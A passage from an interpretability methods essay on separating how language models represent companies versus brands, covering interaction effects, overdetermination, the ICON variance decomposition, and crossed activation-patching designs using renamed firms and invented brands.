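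| Both cues are necessary | 10 | 10 | 10 | 45 | 0 | 35 | 17.5 |

The interaction tells them apart. It is the rate with both cues, minus the two single-cue rates, plus the rate with neither. This comes to −25 points in the first row, 0 in the second and +35 in the third.

The first row is a case of overdetermination, in which an effect has more than one sufficient cause. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) illustrates this with two children who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. If either child had not thrown, the bottle would still have broken, so removing one rock at a time reveals no cause. In the invented experiment, deleting either cue alone from a prompt with both the company and brand cues causes a drop of only 5 points. Erasing a company direction from the activations is also a removal test, so a small effect could mean only that the brand was enough to produce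 the output.

We can estimate how common overdetermination is here. Suppose we run 100 prompts with the model's random choices held fixed, and adding a cue never prevents a recommendation. The model makes 40 recommendations with only the company cue, 40 with only the brand cue, and 45 with both. Because the 45 include all the recommendations made with either cue alone, at least 35 of them occur under each cue alone. Ten of those also occur with neither cue. So at least 25 of the 45 recommendations would occur with either cue alone but not without a cue, and there is no single answer to which cue caused them.

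Mueller proposes testing in both directions, removing a cause when it is present and inserting it when it is absent. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) develop this method for connections inside a model. They show that removal finds causes that are jointly necessary, insertion finds causes that can replace one another, and both find causes whose effects add, so comparing the two sets of results reveals the type of relationship. In their experiments, interchangeable connections were typically backup paths for the same function.

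Sometimes one cause keeps another from acting, which philosophers call preemption. For example, a brand signal might affect the output only after a researcher removes the company signal, and would look irrelevant until then. Mueller cites cases in which one part of a language model takes over when another is disabled. In simultaneous overdetermination, two causes act at once and either alone would have produced the output. Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated this in a large language model, and that the effects of several causes usually add.

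A brand's effect on the output also depends on what else is in the prompt. In the behavioural study *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) asked three models to choose among one real skincare brand and nine invented ones. When all ten products had identical specifications, the models recommended the real brand in every one of 670 trials. When the models chose between two products and the invented brand had better specifications, they picked the real one less than 5 percent of the time. Brand explained only 1.2 percent of the variation in rankings averaged over many conditions, but this average understates its effect when products are otherwise equal.

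### How ICON handles shared variance

The same problem arises when a researcher measures what a layer represents without intervening on it. ICON, the variance decomposition that Rane and colleagues tested on a skin-cancer classifier, works as follows.

1. Collect the activations for a set of inputs, together with labels for every concept and for the outcome the model predicts.
2. Find the weighted combination of activations and the weighted combination of labels that have the greatest covariance with each other. This technique is called partial least squares.
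3. Subtract both combinations from the data and repeat, until a new pair explains less than 1 percent of the total squared covariance.
4. For each pair, rank the concepts by the size of their weights. Starting with the strongest, credit each concept with the variance it explains beyond the concepts ranked above it.
5. Add up each concept's credit over all pairs. The shares of the concepts, the outcome and the unexplained remainder sum to 1.

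A large unexplained share may mean that an important concept is missing from the labels, or that the layer represents some concept non-linearly. However, ICON does not report how much variance two concepts share. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that this shared variance cannot be uniquely attributed to either concept, so assigning it to the stronger one is only a convention.

Suppose a layer's activation is a single number, h = A + B, where A and B are the company and brand labels, each with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The variance of h is 1 + 1 + 2(0.8) = 3.6. Whichever label is added first explains 90 percent of this variance, and the other adds 10 percent. Each concept's own contribution is therefore 10 percent, and the remaining 80 percent is shared. If A had a slightly larger weight than B, ICON would attribute about 90 percent to the company and about 10 percent to the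 brand, although the model represents them almost equally. For this pair, a researcher should also report how much each concept explains when it is added last.

The convention works well for ICON's intended purpose, which is to screen out concepts that a model doesn't rely on. On artificial images with known causes, ICON's error in the layer before the output was 0.22, versus 0.39 for the best of seven alternatives, where 0 is exact and 1 is complete disagreement. In a classifier that predicted binge drinking from brain scans, ICON attributed the final layer mainly to sex. When Rane and colleagues retrained the classifier on data in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated, its accuracy fell from 60 percent to 53, close to chance. They did not test language models, and they recommend checking ICON's findings with further experiments because the method only observes activations.

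### A crossed test for company and brand

A better experiment would vary the company, the brand, the founder and the name separately. Natural texts that do this are rare, but there are some in business history.

| Case | Example | What it separates |
|---|---|---|
| Renamed firm | Facebook, Inc. became Meta in 2021 | The company from its name |
| Sold brand | IBM sold the ThinkPad line to Lenovo in 2005 | The brand from its owner |
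| Departed founder | Steve Jobs left Apple in 1985 and started NeXT | The founder from the company |
| Namesakes | Dove soap (Unilever) and Dove chocolate (Mars) | The name from both company and brand |
| Invented company | Ramp AI | Any of these, without earlier associations |

The ThinkPad's maker is IBM in a text set in 2003 and Lenovo in one set in 2008. Copying a company feature from the later text into the earlier one should change the maker but not the brand. A brand feature should have the same value in both texts, so copying it should change nothing. The texts also differ in date, so a feature for the year could produce the same result as the company feature. Texts set in the same two years about Dell's Latitude laptops, which did not change owner, would provide a control.

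Such cases are few, and they depend on whether the model knows the history. With invented names, a researcher can pair any company with any brand. Suppose each prompt begins by stating that Arvon is based in Oslo and Belmar in Lima, and that Kestrel shoes are advertised for speed and Loma shoes for comfort. The base text then describes a Kestrel shoe made by Arvon. The table shows the expected answers about the maker's location and the advertising after a swap.

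| Source text | Company feature | Brand feature | Feature carrying both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kestrel made by Belmar | Lima, speed | Oslo, speed | Lima, speed |
| Loma made by Arvon | Oslo, speed | Oslo, comfort | Oslo, comfort |
| Loma made by Belmar | Lima, speed | Oslo, comfort | Lima, comfort |

Only the last source distinguishes all three possibilities by itself. An ordinary pair of companies, such as Nike and Adidas, is similar because both the company and the brand change. The Nike and Tesla experiment used that kind of pair but tested only the founder question, which is like the question of where the shoe's maker is based, so the company feature and the mixed feature would have given the same answer.

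To measure how much each feature contributes to a recommendation, the researcher would swap the company feature alone, the brand feature alone, both and neither, and record the change in log-odds each time. The interaction, calculated from these four results, would show whether the two features' effects add, whether the features substitute for each other, or whether they work only together. Patching the whole state at the same site would show whether the effects were larger than the site can normally produce.

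Results from invented companies may not carry over to real ones, because the model learns about Arvon from the prompt but learned about Nike in training, and it may handle the two kinds of knowledge differently. A researcher could train the company feature on invented firms, then test it on real brands that changed owners and real firms that changed names. If changing the feature still changed which company the model named as the ThinkPad's maker, and nothing else it said about the laptop, the feature would be unlikely to depend on the wording of the invented examples.
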